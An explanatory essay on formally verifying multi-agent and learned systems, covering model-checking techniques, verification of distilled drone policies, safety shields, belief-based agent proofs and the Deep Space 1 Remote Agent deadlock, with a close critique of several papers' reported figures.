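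Suppose seven robots on the 20 × 20 floor take turns and enter only empty cells, and the checker has to show that A and B never collide. It can start with a model that records only A's cell, which has 400 states. In this model B could be anywhere, so the checker finds a counterexample in which A drives into B. It then replays this run in the full model, where the run fails because A can't enter an occupied cell. The counterexample is spurious, and the step at which it fails shows which detail is missing. The checker adds B's cell, which gives 160,000 states, searches again, and finds no collision.

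This model leaves out the other five robots. They sometimes block A or B, but the model allows A and B to stay where they are, so it includes every run in which that happens. The same model works for any other pair of robots, so checking its 160,000 states proves that seven robots with more than 10¹⁸ joint positions never collide.

This works because a collision involves only two robots. The same model cannot prove that A eventually reaches its goal, because it allows A to stand still forever. Refinement would have to add the other robots and the order of turns, which would make the model nearly as large as the original. If a system has infinitely many states, refinement may never finish, and for continuous motion the underlying verification problem is undecidable in general.

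### Seventy steps of a vehicle control system

Bounded model checking looks only for counterexamples of limited length. If I describes the starting states, T the transitions and φ the safe states, a run of at most k steps that reaches an unsafe state exists exactly when this formula has a solution:

I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (¬φ(s₀) ∨ … ∨ ¬φ(sₖ))

A satisfiability solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true, can often settle such formulas quickly, even when they have thousands of variables. Every solution is a genuine counterexample in the model. If there is no solution, the system is safe for k steps.

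Fritzsch, Schmid and Wagner (2020), in *Experiences from Large-Scale Model Checking*, used this method on the part of a car's control system that switches to a backup when components fail. From a list of 42 failures, they had to check each one alone and every ordered pair, which makes 42 + 42² = 1,806 cases. Their model had 69 state variables. With decision diagrams, some cases exhausted the computer's memory or ran for hours without a result. With a bound of 70 steps, no specification took longer than 15 minutes, and all 1,806 cases took about 30 hours on 40 processor cores.

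Each step represented 10 milliseconds, so the check covered 0.7 seconds of operation, including the 15 steps that the system needs to start. Fritzsch and colleagues chose the bound because they reasoned that the system is stable after start-up and settles again soon after a failure. This is plausible, but the check did not establish it, and they acknowledge that the bound may make their results unsound.

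A bound is sufficient for a safety property if it is at least the diameter of the system. *Model Checking and the State Explosion Problem* (Clarke, Klieber and colleagues, 2012) defines the diameter as the smallest number of steps in which every reachable state can be reached, and warns that it is hard to compute. On the 20 × 20 floor, a robot needs 38 moves to cross from one corner to the opposite one. If seven robots take turns, a bound of 70 steps gives each of them only ten moves, which is too few for that crossing.

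Induction, the argument used for the two robots taking turns, can remove the bound. A solver needs to check only one step, and it can do so for all states at once. The proof succeeds only if the condition is strong enough to carry over from each state to the next. For many systems it is not, and somebody has to find a stronger condition.

### Checking one robot at a time

The number of joint states grows so quickly because it is the product of the number of states of each component. Compositional proof tries to replace the product with a sum by proving a property of each component separately. If the floor is divided into seven zones, one for each robot, it is enough to prove that each robot stays in its own zone. The largest zone has 58 cells, and the seven checks together cover 400 states.

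When components interact, a proof about one needs assumptions about the others. Suppose A and B exchange parcels in a shared cell, and A enters it only when a light is green. The proof for A can assume that B stays out while the light is green, if a separate proof shows that it does. In general, if component M₁ satisfies φ whenever the assumption α holds, and component M₂ always satisfies α, then M₁‖M₂ ⊨ φ.

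Somebody still has to find an α that is weak enough for M₂ to satisfy and strong enough for the proof about M₁. It must also be much simpler than M₂, or using it saves no work. Such an assumption may not exist for a crowd of robots that constantly react to each other. Assumptions can also be circular, which can leave the property unproved. For example, "A moves once B has moved" and "B moves once A has moved" are both true of two robots that never move, so they can't prove that either robot ever moves.

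### Teams of any size

The check of A and B on 160,000 states did not depend on there being five other robots, so it holds for any number that fits on the floor. More generally, verifiers would like to take a template for one agent and prove that a property holds for every team size n. Such a proof would have to cover an infinite family of finite teams.

No algorithm can decide, for every template and property, whether the property holds for teams of every size, as Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen proved in 1986. A larger team can carry out a longer computation, so one can design the template so that n agents simulate the first n steps of a given computer program and raise a flag if it halts. Deciding whether any team ever raises the flag then means deciding whether the program halts, which Alan Turing had already shown no algorithm can do for every program.

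Checking the first few sizes is not a substitute. If a warehouse has ten chargers, the claim "a robot that needs a charger always finds a free one" holds for every team of up to ten robots and can fail with eleven. For some classes of system, however, there is a proof that a particular size is large enough. A number c is a cutoff for the property φ if

T(c) ⊨ φ ⇔ T(n) ⊨ φ for every n ≥ c

where T(n) is the team with n agents. One check at size c then settles all larger teams, and any smaller ones need their own checks.

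In a small example from Kouvaros and Lomuscio, each robot moves forward along its own track, and all robots complete one step before any begins the next. A robot's sensor may be wrong by one position in either direction, and the robot halts when the reading is 3 or more. It should stop in the region made up of positions 2, 3 and 4. The claim that a robot in this region never leaves it concerns one robot at a time, and its cutoff is 1. A second claim is that a robot that has halted "knows" that every other robot is in the region, meaning that this is true in every reachable state that looks the same to the halted robot. This claim concerns pairs of robots, and its cutoff is 2. An additional robot can always copy an existing one, so it neither creates new behaviour for the pair nor blocks any.

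MCMAS checked the second claim directly for several team sizes. The model with 60 robots had 3.6 × 10⁵⁷ reachable states and took 868 seconds, and with 90 robots MCMAS could not finish building the model within an hour. With the cutoff, it needed only the two-robot model, which has 201 states, and it settled the claim for every team size in under a tenth of a second. A finite, fully described task can therefore be too large to search directly even when a question about infinitely many such tasks can be answered quickly.

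This result holds only if the agents are identical and each action involves either one agent or all of them together. The specification also may not use the "at the next step" operator, because it can be used to count agents, which makes the problem undecidable again. The robots on the grid do not fit this framework, since whether one may enter a cell depends on where the others are.

Counter abstraction suits swarms of interchangeable agents. The model records only how many agents are in each state. If 100 trains can each be outside a tunnel, entering it or inside it, they have 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, joint states but only 5,151 combinations of counts. To cover any number of trains, the model can reduce each count to "none", "one" or "more than one", which leaves at most 27 combinations for the trains. When a train leaves a group of "more than one", either one or more than one may remain,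 so the model has to allow both, which makes it an over-approximation.

The reduced counts cannot express a limit of five trains, although a modeller can make them finer. They also do not show whether the same train keeps waiting. The method works best when there are many agents with few local states each. If each agent's local state is one of 400 cells, there are 3⁴⁰⁰ combinations of counts, far more than the joint positions of seven robots. Kouvaros and Lomuscio note that earlier work had automated counter abstraction only for a narrow class of systems.

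Tools for specialised classes continue to improve. Threshold automata are models of protocols in which a process acts once it has received enough messages, such as messages from more than half of the participants. *TACO* (2026) presents three algorithms for them. At least one was faster than the only existing alternative on all but two benchmarks. On another benchmark, two of the three failed to finish within 20 minutes.

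### Teams whose members come and go

A cutoff covers teams of any size, but it normally assumes that the size stays fixed during a run. Kouvaros and colleagues dropped this assumption in their 2019 work on agents that join and leave. They proved that the general problem is undecidable by using agents to represent the counters of an abstract machine. A counter can increase when an agent joins, and it can drop at any time because agents may leave at any time. No algorithm can always decide whether such an unreliable machine halts from every starting state.

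They then found two classes of system for which some verification is possible. In what they call collective systems, an agent's next state may depend on which actions the others perform, but not on who performs them or how many do. This definition fits swarms of robots that form a common opinion by exchanging messages with their neighbours, but excludes systems in which agents must take turns using a shared resource. An algorithm can always decide whether a collective system has a given property of the kind they study.

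The method includes every agent from the start of a run, using a "waiting" state for agents that have yet to join and a "gone" state for those that have left. The number of agents is then fixed within each run, though still unknown, so existing methods for teams of any size apply. This relies on the assumption that only finitely many agents join during any one run.

In the second class, interleaved systems, only one kind of action happens at a time. The paper's example of trains sharing a tunnel belongs to this class. The problem remains undecidable here, so the paper offers a partial procedure that looks for a cutoff or another known way to settle the question. Any answer the procedure gives is correct, but it may end without one.

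They built both methods into a tool, MCMAS-OP, which Imperial College London's *Verifying Unbounded and Open Systems* lists as experimental. For a swarm of robots, the tool took 30 seconds to build a model with 1.49 million reachable states, and it confirmed all three properties they tested. The tunnel needed only 45 states and about two thousandths of a second. The tool proved that two trains are never in the tunnel together, however many come and go. It also showed that a red signal may never turn green again, which happens when a train disappears from the system while inside the tunnel.

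## What was verified for a team of learned agents with five actions

The robots and trains in these examples follow rules that a person wrote. Many newer systems learn their behaviour through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually shifts towards those that earn reward. The result is a policy, a function from what an agent perceives to what it does. The policy is usually a neural network, and its numerical weights don't contain a short rule that a verifier could reason about.

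In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) tried to verify the learned communication policies of a team of simulated drones. The drones' world is bounded in every respect, so no weakness in the result can come from an incomplete list of events.

### Training the drones

Three, five or seven drones search a 20 × 20 grid for three stationary targets. At each step, a drone stays where it is or moves up, down, left or right, and it sends one of 128 messages to the drones within eight cells. It can see a target only within two cells. An episode ends when the team has captured all three targets or after 200 steps. The drones start in random cells, but every move has a fixed effect.

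The networks learn which messages to send and how to respond to them, without anyone assigning the messages meanings. The learning technique builds on Farooq and Iqbal's *Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization* (2026). Training gives 10 points for each target and 100 for capturing all three, and deducts 1 point for a collision and 0.01 points for each step. Because the penalty for a collision is only a tenth of the reward for a target, training discourages collisions without ruling them out.

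The specification allows for this. It does not require that drones never collide, only that the probability of a collision during an episode is at most 1%. In probabilistic computation tree logic, a temporal logic with probabilities, this reads

P≤0.01 [F collision]

### From a network to a decision tree

A decision tree chooses an action through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the nearest target is within three cells. Distillation trains a simple model to imitate a neural network. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) uses distillation to produce decision trees that a verifier can handle. Its algorithm, VIPER, lets the current tree act, adds what the network would have done in the states the tree reached to the training data, and trains a new tree on all of it. VIPER gives more weight to states where a wrong action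 has worse consequences. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to teams.

Farooq and Iqbal use a simpler procedure. They record 100,000 decisions from 1,000 episodes and fit a decision tree for each drone, giving every imitation error the same weight. Trees that use only the drones' raw observations match 78.2% of the networks' actions. With 50 hand-designed features, such as the distance to the nearest neighbour and the messages received, agreement rises to 97.9% for five drones. Each of these trees contains about 1,800 questions.

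A drone makes 200 decisions in a full episode, so at a disagreement rate of 2.1%, its tree and its network disagree about four times per full episode on average. If disagreements were independent, a single drone would complete only about 1.4% of full-length episodes without one.

### From a tree to a Markov chain

Farooq and Iqbal then translate the trees into the language of PRISM, a model checker for probabilistic systems. The resulting model is a Markov chain, which specifies the probability of each possible next state. Its variables include the time, the captured targets, and the drones' positions, velocities, messages and recent actions.

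PRISM must evaluate every condition in a tree from these variables, so the translator rewrites the conditions in whole numbers. For example, "the distance is at most 3.5" becomes "the squared distance is at most 12". The two are equivalent because 3.5² is 12.25 and squared distances on a grid are whole numbers. The translator converted every condition it encountered.

The fixed vocabulary of messages also helped with verification. Farooq and Iqbal repeated the experiment with two systems whose drones exchange lists of real numbers, which they had to sort into 128 groups for PRISM. The trees for these systems matched only 86.3% and 84.7% of the networks' actions, and verification took about three hours instead of 52 minutes.

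The model randomizes the drones' starting cells and their actions. The random actions represent uncertainty in the trees, since decisions that reach the same end point of a tree do not always agree. The model takes the tree's action with an average probability of 94% and otherwise takes a random alternative. Farooq and Iqbal do not claim that this makes the model conservative. Removing the random alternatives lowers the collision probability only from 0.3% to 0.25%.

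### Checking two drones at a time

Five drones have about 10¹³ joint positions, too many to check together. But every collision involves a pair of drones, so Farooq and Iqbal calculate a probability for each pair and add them up:

P(any collision) ≤ Σ P(i and j collide), summed over all pairs i < j

This is the union bound. It holds even if collisions are correlated, and it overestimates only because it counts an episode more than once if several pairs collide. For three drones, Farooq and Iqbal could also check the whole team at once. They found a collision probability of 0.10%, compared with a union bound of 0.12%.

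| Drones | Pairs | Reported states | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 142,000 | 18 minutes |
| 5 | 10 | 1.28 million | 52 minutes |
| 7 | 21 | 9.87 million | 3 hours 46 minutes |

The state counts are hard to reconcile with the description of the model. The paper gives about 160,000 reachable states for two drones and fewer for three. But two drones can start in 159,600 different pairs of cells, and each state also includes messages, captured targets and the time step. The times still suggest that the method is practical for small teams.

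Each pair's behaviour also depends on messages from its neighbours, so a model of drones A and B has to represent C, D and E too. Farooq and Iqbal ran another 1,000 episodes and sorted each neighbour's situation into one of 48 types, based on the neighbour's region of the grid, the number of drones nearby and their distance. For each type, they estimated how likely each next move was. Of the 48 types, 44 occurred, with a median of 87 samples each.

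This model gives the neighbours' moves the frequencies seen in a sample, so it can leave out moves that the neighbours sometimes make. It is therefore not an over-approximation, unlike the two-robot model that stood in for a team of seven. If a neighbour makes a certain move in 1% of situations of some type, 87 independent samples of such situations have a 42% chance of missing it.

### Sixteen of eighteen requirements

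For five drones, the model met 16 of 18 requirements, including all five that concern safety. Farooq and Iqbal also ran the original networks in 10,000 simulated episodes to check some of the results.

| Requirement | Threshold | Model | Simulated networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two drones share a cell | At most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| A drone violates the boundary | At most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Drones always keep a minimum separation | At least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
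| The team gets stuck | At most 2% | 0.8% | – |
| All drones stay linked by messages | At least 90% | 94.3% | – |
| The team captures at least one target | At least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| Drones coordinate a capture | At least 75% | 82.4% | 86.1% |
| The team captures all targets within 200 steps | At least 50% | **43.8%** | 48.2% |
| Drones take on different roles | At least 75% | **68.8%** | – |

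The two properties that failed, in bold, are full capture and role differentiation. Role differentiation requires that at some time one drone is more than twice as far from a target as another drone is. Neither failure makes the drones more likely to collide.

The 43.8% probability of full capture conflicts with another result. The paper also reports that the model meets a requirement that the team capture at least three targets with a probability of at least 70%. There are only three targets, and both requirements cover 200 steps, so they describe the same event, and at least one result or definition must be wrong.

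Two drones in neighbouring cells that swap places would probably crash in reality, but the first requirement does not count this as a collision because they never share a cell. A minimum separation of two cells, the paper's example, would rule out such swaps, but the threshold for separation allows violations in 5% of episodes.

### What carries over to the networks

The figure of 0.3% is for the trees, but the networks fly the drones. Farooq and Iqbal give a worst-case bound for the difference. As long as a tree and its network choose the same actions, they produce the same run, so the network can cause an additional collision only after a disagreement. If the trees collide with probability p̂, the disagreement rate is ε and an episode has H steps, the networks' collision probability is at most

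p̂ + H × ε = 0.003 + 200 × 0.021 = 4.203

A probability cannot exceed 1, so this bound is uninformative, as Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge. To keep the total below 1%, the disagreement rate could be at most 0.0035%, which is 600 times lower than the measured rate. The formula also counts only one decision per step, but five drones make five. Counting all five would raise the second term from 4.2 to 21.

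Farooq and Iqbal found that only 7% of disagreements occur when another drone is within two cells, and they suggest this is why the safety results transfer well. Their explanation is plausible, but it does not make the bound useful. Even if only those disagreements mattered, the second term for one drone would be 0.07 × 4.2, or about 29%. Other disagreements matter too, because a different move in open space can lead to a collision later.

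The best evidence about the networks is therefore the simulation, which gave a collision probability of 0.2%. Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge that they verify an abstraction of the policies and rely on simulation to connect it to the networks. But if the simulation has to confirm the 0.3%, it is unclear what the proof adds. It may be useful that an engineer can inspect the trees, and that PRISM can recalculate the results for other starting positions, such as a tight cluster, without new trees. However, the neighbour model comes from episodes with scattered starts, so it may be wrong for a cluster.

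### An error of 1.68 percentage points

Farooq and Iqbal also consider errors in the neighbour model. Halving the data behind it changed the collision estimate by 0.08 percentage points. They treat this as the largest possible error for one pair and multiply it by the 21 pairs in a team of seven, which gives 1.68 percentage points. They conclude that the total for seven drones is still "well below the 1% safety threshold".

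But adding their estimate of 0.41% for seven drones to 1.68% gives 2.09%, about twice the limit. Five drones would also exceed it, at 0.3 + 10 × 0.08 = 1.1%.

A more charitable reading is that 0.08 points was the change in the whole team's total. It should then be added only once, which would put seven drones at 0.49%. Even so, an experiment with half the data shows only how sensitive an estimate is to the amount of data, and cannot set a limit on its error.

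Farooq and Iqbal propose replacing each estimated probability in the neighbour model with a 99% confidence interval and having PRISM use the worst value in each interval. They expect this to raise the collision bound for five drones from 0.3% to about 0.8%. This would be an improvement, but the result would still be statistical. The model would need more than 44 such intervals, and if the errors are independent, the chance that even 44 all contain the true value is only 64%.

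### Why ten drones strain the bound

A team of ten drones has 45 pairs. If each pair collides with probability 0.03%, the average for five drones, the union bound is 1.35%. Farooq and Iqbal describe this as approaching the 1% limit, but 1.35% exceeds that limit. At the same rate, eight drones would pass with 0.84% and nine would fail with 1.08%. The average for seven drones was lower, about 0.02% per pair, and at that rate ten drones would just pass with 0.88%.

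Farooq and Iqbal attribute the problem to the bound's growing pessimism and suggest tighter formulas. Tighter formulas would hardly help while collisions are rare, because few episodes then contain more than one. If the 45 pairs collided independently, the true probability would be 1.34%, almost the same as the bound. The main problem is that the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the team size, while the limit for the whole team stays at 1%. Each pair in a team of ten is therefore allowed a collision probability of only 0.022%, compared with 0.1% in a team of five.

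### Avoiding the imitation

A verifier can avoid distillation by querying the network itself. COOL-MC, a tool described in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026), begins at the starting state, queries the policy for an action in every state it reaches, and adds only the states that action can lead to.

*Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (Gross, 2025) applied the method to teams. In one test, three agents collected coins on a 4 × 4 grid. The method took 47 seconds to compute a collision probability of 36% from a model with only 199 states. The high figure is unsurprising because Gross was not trying to train good policies. Unlike the 0.3% for the drones, it describes the networks themselves, because the model contains no imitation of them.

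The method requires agents that take turns, see the whole state and have no memory, and the number of states still limits what it can verify. Verification of a full battle between two agents in a simplified version of the game Pokémon did not finish within 24 hours. The drones move simultaneously and start in random cells, so a model of five of them would have about 10¹³ starting states alone.

The alternative is to use the tree as the policy. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) train a tree, verify it, and retrain it from the states that lead to violations. Their model over-approximates the motion, so a "safe" verdict is a proof. In one task, a car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. In 53 of 60 attempts, they obtained a tree that provably reaches the goal within 200 steps from every permitted start. In a second task, balancing a pole on a cart, the verifier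 usually ran out of memory, and they proved no tree safe for all 200 steps.

König and colleagues also tested a decision tree for pole balancing that VIPER had distilled from a network. It failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states, so 1,000 trial runs would almost certainly have shown no failure. These tasks have only one agent and few variables.

If the drones flew with their trees instead of their networks, there would be no need to transfer results from the trees to the networks. By Farooq and Iqbal's figures, the team would capture all targets slightly less often, in about 44% of episodes instead of 48%. The drones would still need something else to choose their messages, because the trees select only movements, and the neighbour model would still rest on samples.

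### One decision or a whole run

Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, distinguish between step-wise and multi-step verification. A step-wise check asks whether a policy f can choose an unsafe action from a set Y for any input in a set X:

Is there an x ∈ X such that f(x) ∈ Y?

For example, X could contain all the sensor readings a robot might receive with an obstacle directly ahead, and Y the action "forward". This check needs no model of how the world responds, which is partly why its tools are the most mature. A multi-step check asks whether any run of the policy in its environment, from any permitted start, reaches an unsafe state. It therefore needs a model of the closed loop, and the number of states can grow quickly. Marzari and colleagues note that multi-step methods lack standard benchmarks.

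A policy can pass every step-wise check and still fail over time. Even if each drone provably never enters an occupied cell, two drones can enter the same empty cell at once, as the two robots on the nine-cell floor could under their first rule. Farooq and Iqbal chose the harder, multi-step question, which explains part of their loss of rigour.

Another difficulty is that the drones' networks are recurrent, meaning they carry a memory from step to step. The same situation can therefore lead to different actions, depending on what happened before. The trees use only a short summary of the last five steps.

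Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, estimate what share of a network's possible memory states would lead to an undesired action in a given situation. They prove that computing this share exactly is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Their method instead samples memory states and uses a classifier, trained on states recorded during learning, to discard those that could never arise. On a 4 × 4 navigation task, a slow exact calculation gave a violation rate of 1.44%. Their method gave 1.42%, while sampling without the classifier gave 23.87%.

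Another test involved two agents that have to push a box together on a 20 × 20 grid. The measured violation rate was 1.73%, with an error of at most 2.12 percentage points at 99% confidence, so the true rate could be as high as 3.85%. This guarantee assumes that the recorded memories cover what can happen after training, and it applies only to the single decision of whether an agent in front of the box pushes it.

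Marzari and Marchesini check each agent separately and report the worse result. This works for the box because each agent's push is right or wrong by itself. But whether an agent is right to enter an empty cell depends on what the other agent does at the same moment. One open problem that Marzari and colleagues list is determining when separate checks are enough to show that a team is safe.

### Blocking unsafe moves

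A shield is a component that blocks or overrides an agent's unsafe actions while it runs. If the shield is correct, the safety guarantee holds for any policy, so nobody has to verify the network. The guarantee still depends on a model. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) describes a shielded agent's decisions as safe "within the assumed model".

Shields are harder to build for teams. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives an example in which two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the only unsafe outcome is both choosing 1. One can think of 1 as entering a shared cell and 0 as waiting. A shield that controls only one agent has to forbid 1, because the other agent might choose it too. If each agent has such a shield, neither can ever enter. But if one agent commits to waiting,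 the other may enter. Adalat and colleagues search for sets of such commitments and prove each set safe as a whole before the agents use it. Their proof requires a finite model that exactly represents everything relevant to safety.

In *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Yang and Yoshida (2026) built shields for agents with the same five actions as the drones. The agents cannot communicate and see only nearby cells. In the table, three agents move on a 4 × 4 grid with nine obstacles, choosing randomly among the permitted actions.

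| Shield | Range of vision | Runs with a collision | Runs in which the shield finds no safe action | Runs in which all agents reach their targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96.9% | – | 3.1% |
| Cautious | 1 cell | 0% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Permissive | 1 cell | 0% | 41.4% | 25.6% |
| Permissive | 2 cells | 0% | 2.2% | 53.3% |

Both shields prevented every collision, but either the agents barely moved or the shield had no safe action available in some situations. Better vision considerably reduced the second problem. The grids had only seven free cells for three agents, and an open floor leaves much more room to avoid others.

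A much simpler shield would be enough to keep the drones from sharing cells. It would let a drone enter a cell only if no other drone is in that cell or directly next to it. Two drones about to enter the same cell would both be next to it, so the shield would stop both. It would also stop a drone from entering a cell where another is waiting. Drones that start in different cells would therefore never share one, whatever actions their networks output and however many drones there are. Each drone would need the positions of others up to two moves away, and drones that block each other may capture fewer targets.

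The bounded grid makes this short proof possible because the rule has to handle only five actions with known effects. It also let Farooq and Iqbal translate every question in their trees and calculate 18 probabilities. Their 0.3% is not a strict guarantee because they approximated the networks with trees and the neighbours with sampled frequencies. Having a complete list of events does not correct either approximation.

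## How assumptions about the environment are stated and checked

Farooq and Iqbal could list everything that can happen on the drones' grid. Outside such a grid, a modeller has to decide what to assume about the environment. The modeller can allow any event, give each event a probability, or assume that certain events never happen and prove the specification only for that case.

Over-approximation, which means allowing anything the environment might do, typically fails by causing false alarms. In the example of the two robots that take turns, model E′ let a robot slide two cells on any move, so verification with E′ rejected a rule that is safe on a dry floor.

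Suppose the modeller instead gives a slide a probability of 1 in 1,000, and the robots make 50 moves a day in which a slide would cause a collision. If slides are independent, the chance of at least one collision in a day is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or 4.9%. If a freshly mopped floor raises the real probability of a slide to 1 in 100, the chance is 39.5%. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, so rechecking it would not reveal that the assumed probability is wrong.

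Probabilities that are accurate individually can also be combined wrongly. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018) hope to prove theorems that start from a sensor's reliability, for example that its data are correct 98% of the time. Two such sensors are both wrong 0.04% of the time if their errors are independent. If the same fog disrupts both, the figure can be as high as 2%, 50 times greater.

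The remaining option is assume-guarantee reasoning, which treats the environment the way a compositional proof treats a neighbouring component. The modeller states an assumption A about the environment E, such as "every move carries a robot exactly one cell", and proves that the property φ holds if A holds. Somebody may be able to prove that E satisfies A if E is another program, but if E is a floor or a street, A needs other evidence. In these physical environments, the typical failure is that A is false.

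### Checking decisions against every sensor report

A satellite's sensors measure quantities such as fuel pressure, but its high-level decisions may depend only on whether a thruster is broken. In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) use this difference to verify decisions without modelling the physical world. They assign the decisions to a separate program called a rational agent, which stores beliefs, goals and plans. A belief is an entry in the program's memory, such as "thruster x is broken", and may be false. A plan specifies what to do when certain beliefs and goals are present.

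A later paper by Dennis, also titled *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, gives an example with two plans: "if you believe there is an obstacle, stop" and "if you believe there is a path, follow it". The sensors can report an obstacle, a path, both or neither, so a checker has to examine four cases. If the plans have the wrong priority, the robot drives on when it detects both. Dennis says the errors her group finds are typically of this kind, where the program does not correctly specify what to do when several events happen together.

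With n yes-or-no reports, there are 2ⁿ combinations at each step. Four reports give 16 combinations, and 20 give more than a million. The checker allows any combination to follow any other, so the result holds however the world behaves, as long as it affects the agent only through those n reports.

The specification changes too. A safety property normally has the form G ¬bad. Fisher and colleagues replace it with

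G B(¬bad)

where B means "the agent believes". They explain the new property as "the agent never believes that something bad happens", but the formula requires more than that. An agent with no belief either way about an obstacle satisfies their sentence but not the formula, which requires it to believe at every moment that all is well.

### From beliefs to facts

One of the agents that Dennis and colleagues verified controls a robot searching for a survivor on a three-by-three grid. The model checker proved that if the robot never believes it sees the survivor, it eventually believes it has visited all nine squares. This concerns only the robot's beliefs. To show that the robot actually finds the survivor, they added three assumptions:

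- The robot believes it sees the survivor exactly when they are in the same square.
- The robot believes it is in a square exactly when it is there.
- The survivor does not move.

The proof is then by contradiction. Suppose the robot never believes it sees the survivor. It eventually believes it has visited every square, and because its beliefs about its position are correct, it has. One of those squares contained the survivor, so the robot must have believed it saw the survivor there, which contradicts the supposition.

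The proof fails without the last assumption, because the robot may never find a survivor who crawls into a square it has already searched. With this method, the assumption appears in the theorem, where a rescue team can read it and object. If the modeller had instead programmed a simulated survivor to stay still, the assumption would be hidden in the code.

Assume-guarantee reasoning can also combine proofs about the parts of a single machine. Dennis describes a rescue rover in which each component has a contract: if the component receives an input while its assumption holds, it eventually produces an output that meets its guarantee. Because one component's output is another's input, a prover can chain the contracts together. Dennis and her coworkers used them to show that if every available route is too long for the battery, the rover eventually plans a trip to its charger, unless no route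 leads there. The proof is weakened by the contract for the component that selects goals, which covers all positions even though they had checked that component only for particular ones.

### A satellite with a broken thruster

Dennis and colleagues also verified an agent that engineers had already written and tested for satellites flying in formation. The agent is meant to move a satellite to its place in a line and, if a fuel line breaks, switch the thruster to its spare fuel line. The checker runs the agent's actual code and, whenever the agent acts, tries every combination of the selected reports that the agent could receive in response.

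| What may break | What the agent eventually believes | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | It is holding its position | 33 | 10 seconds |
| Thruster x | It is holding its position | 2,890 | 7 minutes 19 seconds |
| Any of three thrusters | It is holding its position, or a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 1 hour 18 minutes 42 seconds |

All three results assume that the satellite's navigation software supplies a plan on request. The first two also assume that carrying out the plan brings the satellite to its position, and the result for thruster x assumes that switching fuel lines repairs it. Dennis and colleagues could not check the stronger conclusion that the satellite holds its position when all three thrusters could break, because the automaton for the formula became too large.

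The check found errors that simulation and tests on physical hardware had missed. For example, the agent had no suitable plan when a thruster broke again after a repair, or when a report of a break arrived after the agent had abandoned the manoeuvre. Such sequences are rare in simulation, but the check covered them because it tried every report at every step.

Allowing any report from a fixed list still assumes that the list is complete. For a group of satellites, Dennis and colleagues took the list of possible messages from the code of the other agents. They point out that their results therefore do not cover corrupted messages or messages from an unknown sender.

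### Innocent mistakes

If such a proof succeeds, the agent never chooses an action that it believes to be unsafe, but a false belief may still lead it to choose an unsafe one. Fisher and colleagues accept this limit partly because nobody can model the real world exactly, so nobody can prove what an action will do there. They also argue that people judge each other in a similar way, and consider a competent person to have behaved safely if that person made the safest choice given the available information.

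The argument made by Fisher and colleagues is strongest for certification. When regulators assess an aircraft, they usually assume that its pilot will try to keep it safe, and they cannot inspect the pilot's intentions. Because an agent's plans can be inspected, verification can establish more about its choices than anyone can establish about a human pilot's. Fisher and colleagues translated three rules of the air, including the rule to turn right when another aircraft approaches head-on, into formulas about an unmanned aircraft's beliefs, and verified an agent against them.

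A proof that an agent acts correctly on its beliefs protects people only to the extent that those beliefs are true. Someone standing in front of a vehicle is in much the same danger whether it fails to detect them or ignores them. In Dennis and colleagues' cruise-control example, the checker proved that the agent accelerates only if it believes it is a safe distance from the car ahead. The proof assumes that another component correctly calculates whether the distance is safe. Fisher and colleagues treat the accuracy of beliefs as a separate analysis, which may be manageable for a satellite that measures its own fuel pressure but is most of the problem for a car that has to recognise pedestrians in camera images.

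### An error that returned in unchecked code

In May 1999 an experimental program called the Remote Agent took control of the NASA spacecraft Deep Space 1. Ground controllers gave it goals, and it planned and carried out the steps itself. Two years earlier, NASA researchers had used the model checker SPIN on part of its Executive, the component that runs tasks and handles conflicts between them. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes both that check and what happened in flight.

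If a task on the spacecraft needs the camera to stay on, for example, it locks this condition so that no other task can switch the camera off. The researchers checked that every task releases its locks before it ends and that, if a locked condition fails, every task that depends on it stops. They reduced about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model, which took about twelve person-weeks. SPIN typically explored between 3,000 and 200,000 states in at most 20 seconds. The satellite agent's checker explored only three or four states a second in its longest run, mainly because it ran the real program instead of a small model.

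The check found five errors, one of which only wasted time. Another involved a task that sleeps until something changes on the spacecraft. Before sleeping, the task reads a counter to see whether a change has occurred since its last reading. If a change occurs after this reading but before the task sleeps, the task misses it.

The Remote Agent began its flight test on 17 May. About 20 hours later, controllers noticed that it had not shut down the ion engine on schedule. Two tasks were each waiting for a signal from the other, because one had missed a signal in this same gap between checking and sleeping. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) reports that the deadlock had not occurred once in thousands of opportunities on the ground. The faulty code was in a different part of the Executive, which programmers had written after the 1997 check ended.

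A group at NASA that did not know the cause then tried to find it with model checking. Some members picked out about 700 suspicious lines of code, others built a model from them, and by the end of the weekend the checker had produced the deadlock. Several of them recognised the pattern from 1997, which helped.

The deadlock is good evidence that model checking finds faults that testing misses. It also shows that checking one component establishes little about the next, even when the same kind of error is already known. Finding no errors in 1997 would not have proved even the examined part correct, because Havelund and colleagues simplified the code informally and acknowledge that they may have removed errors in doing so.

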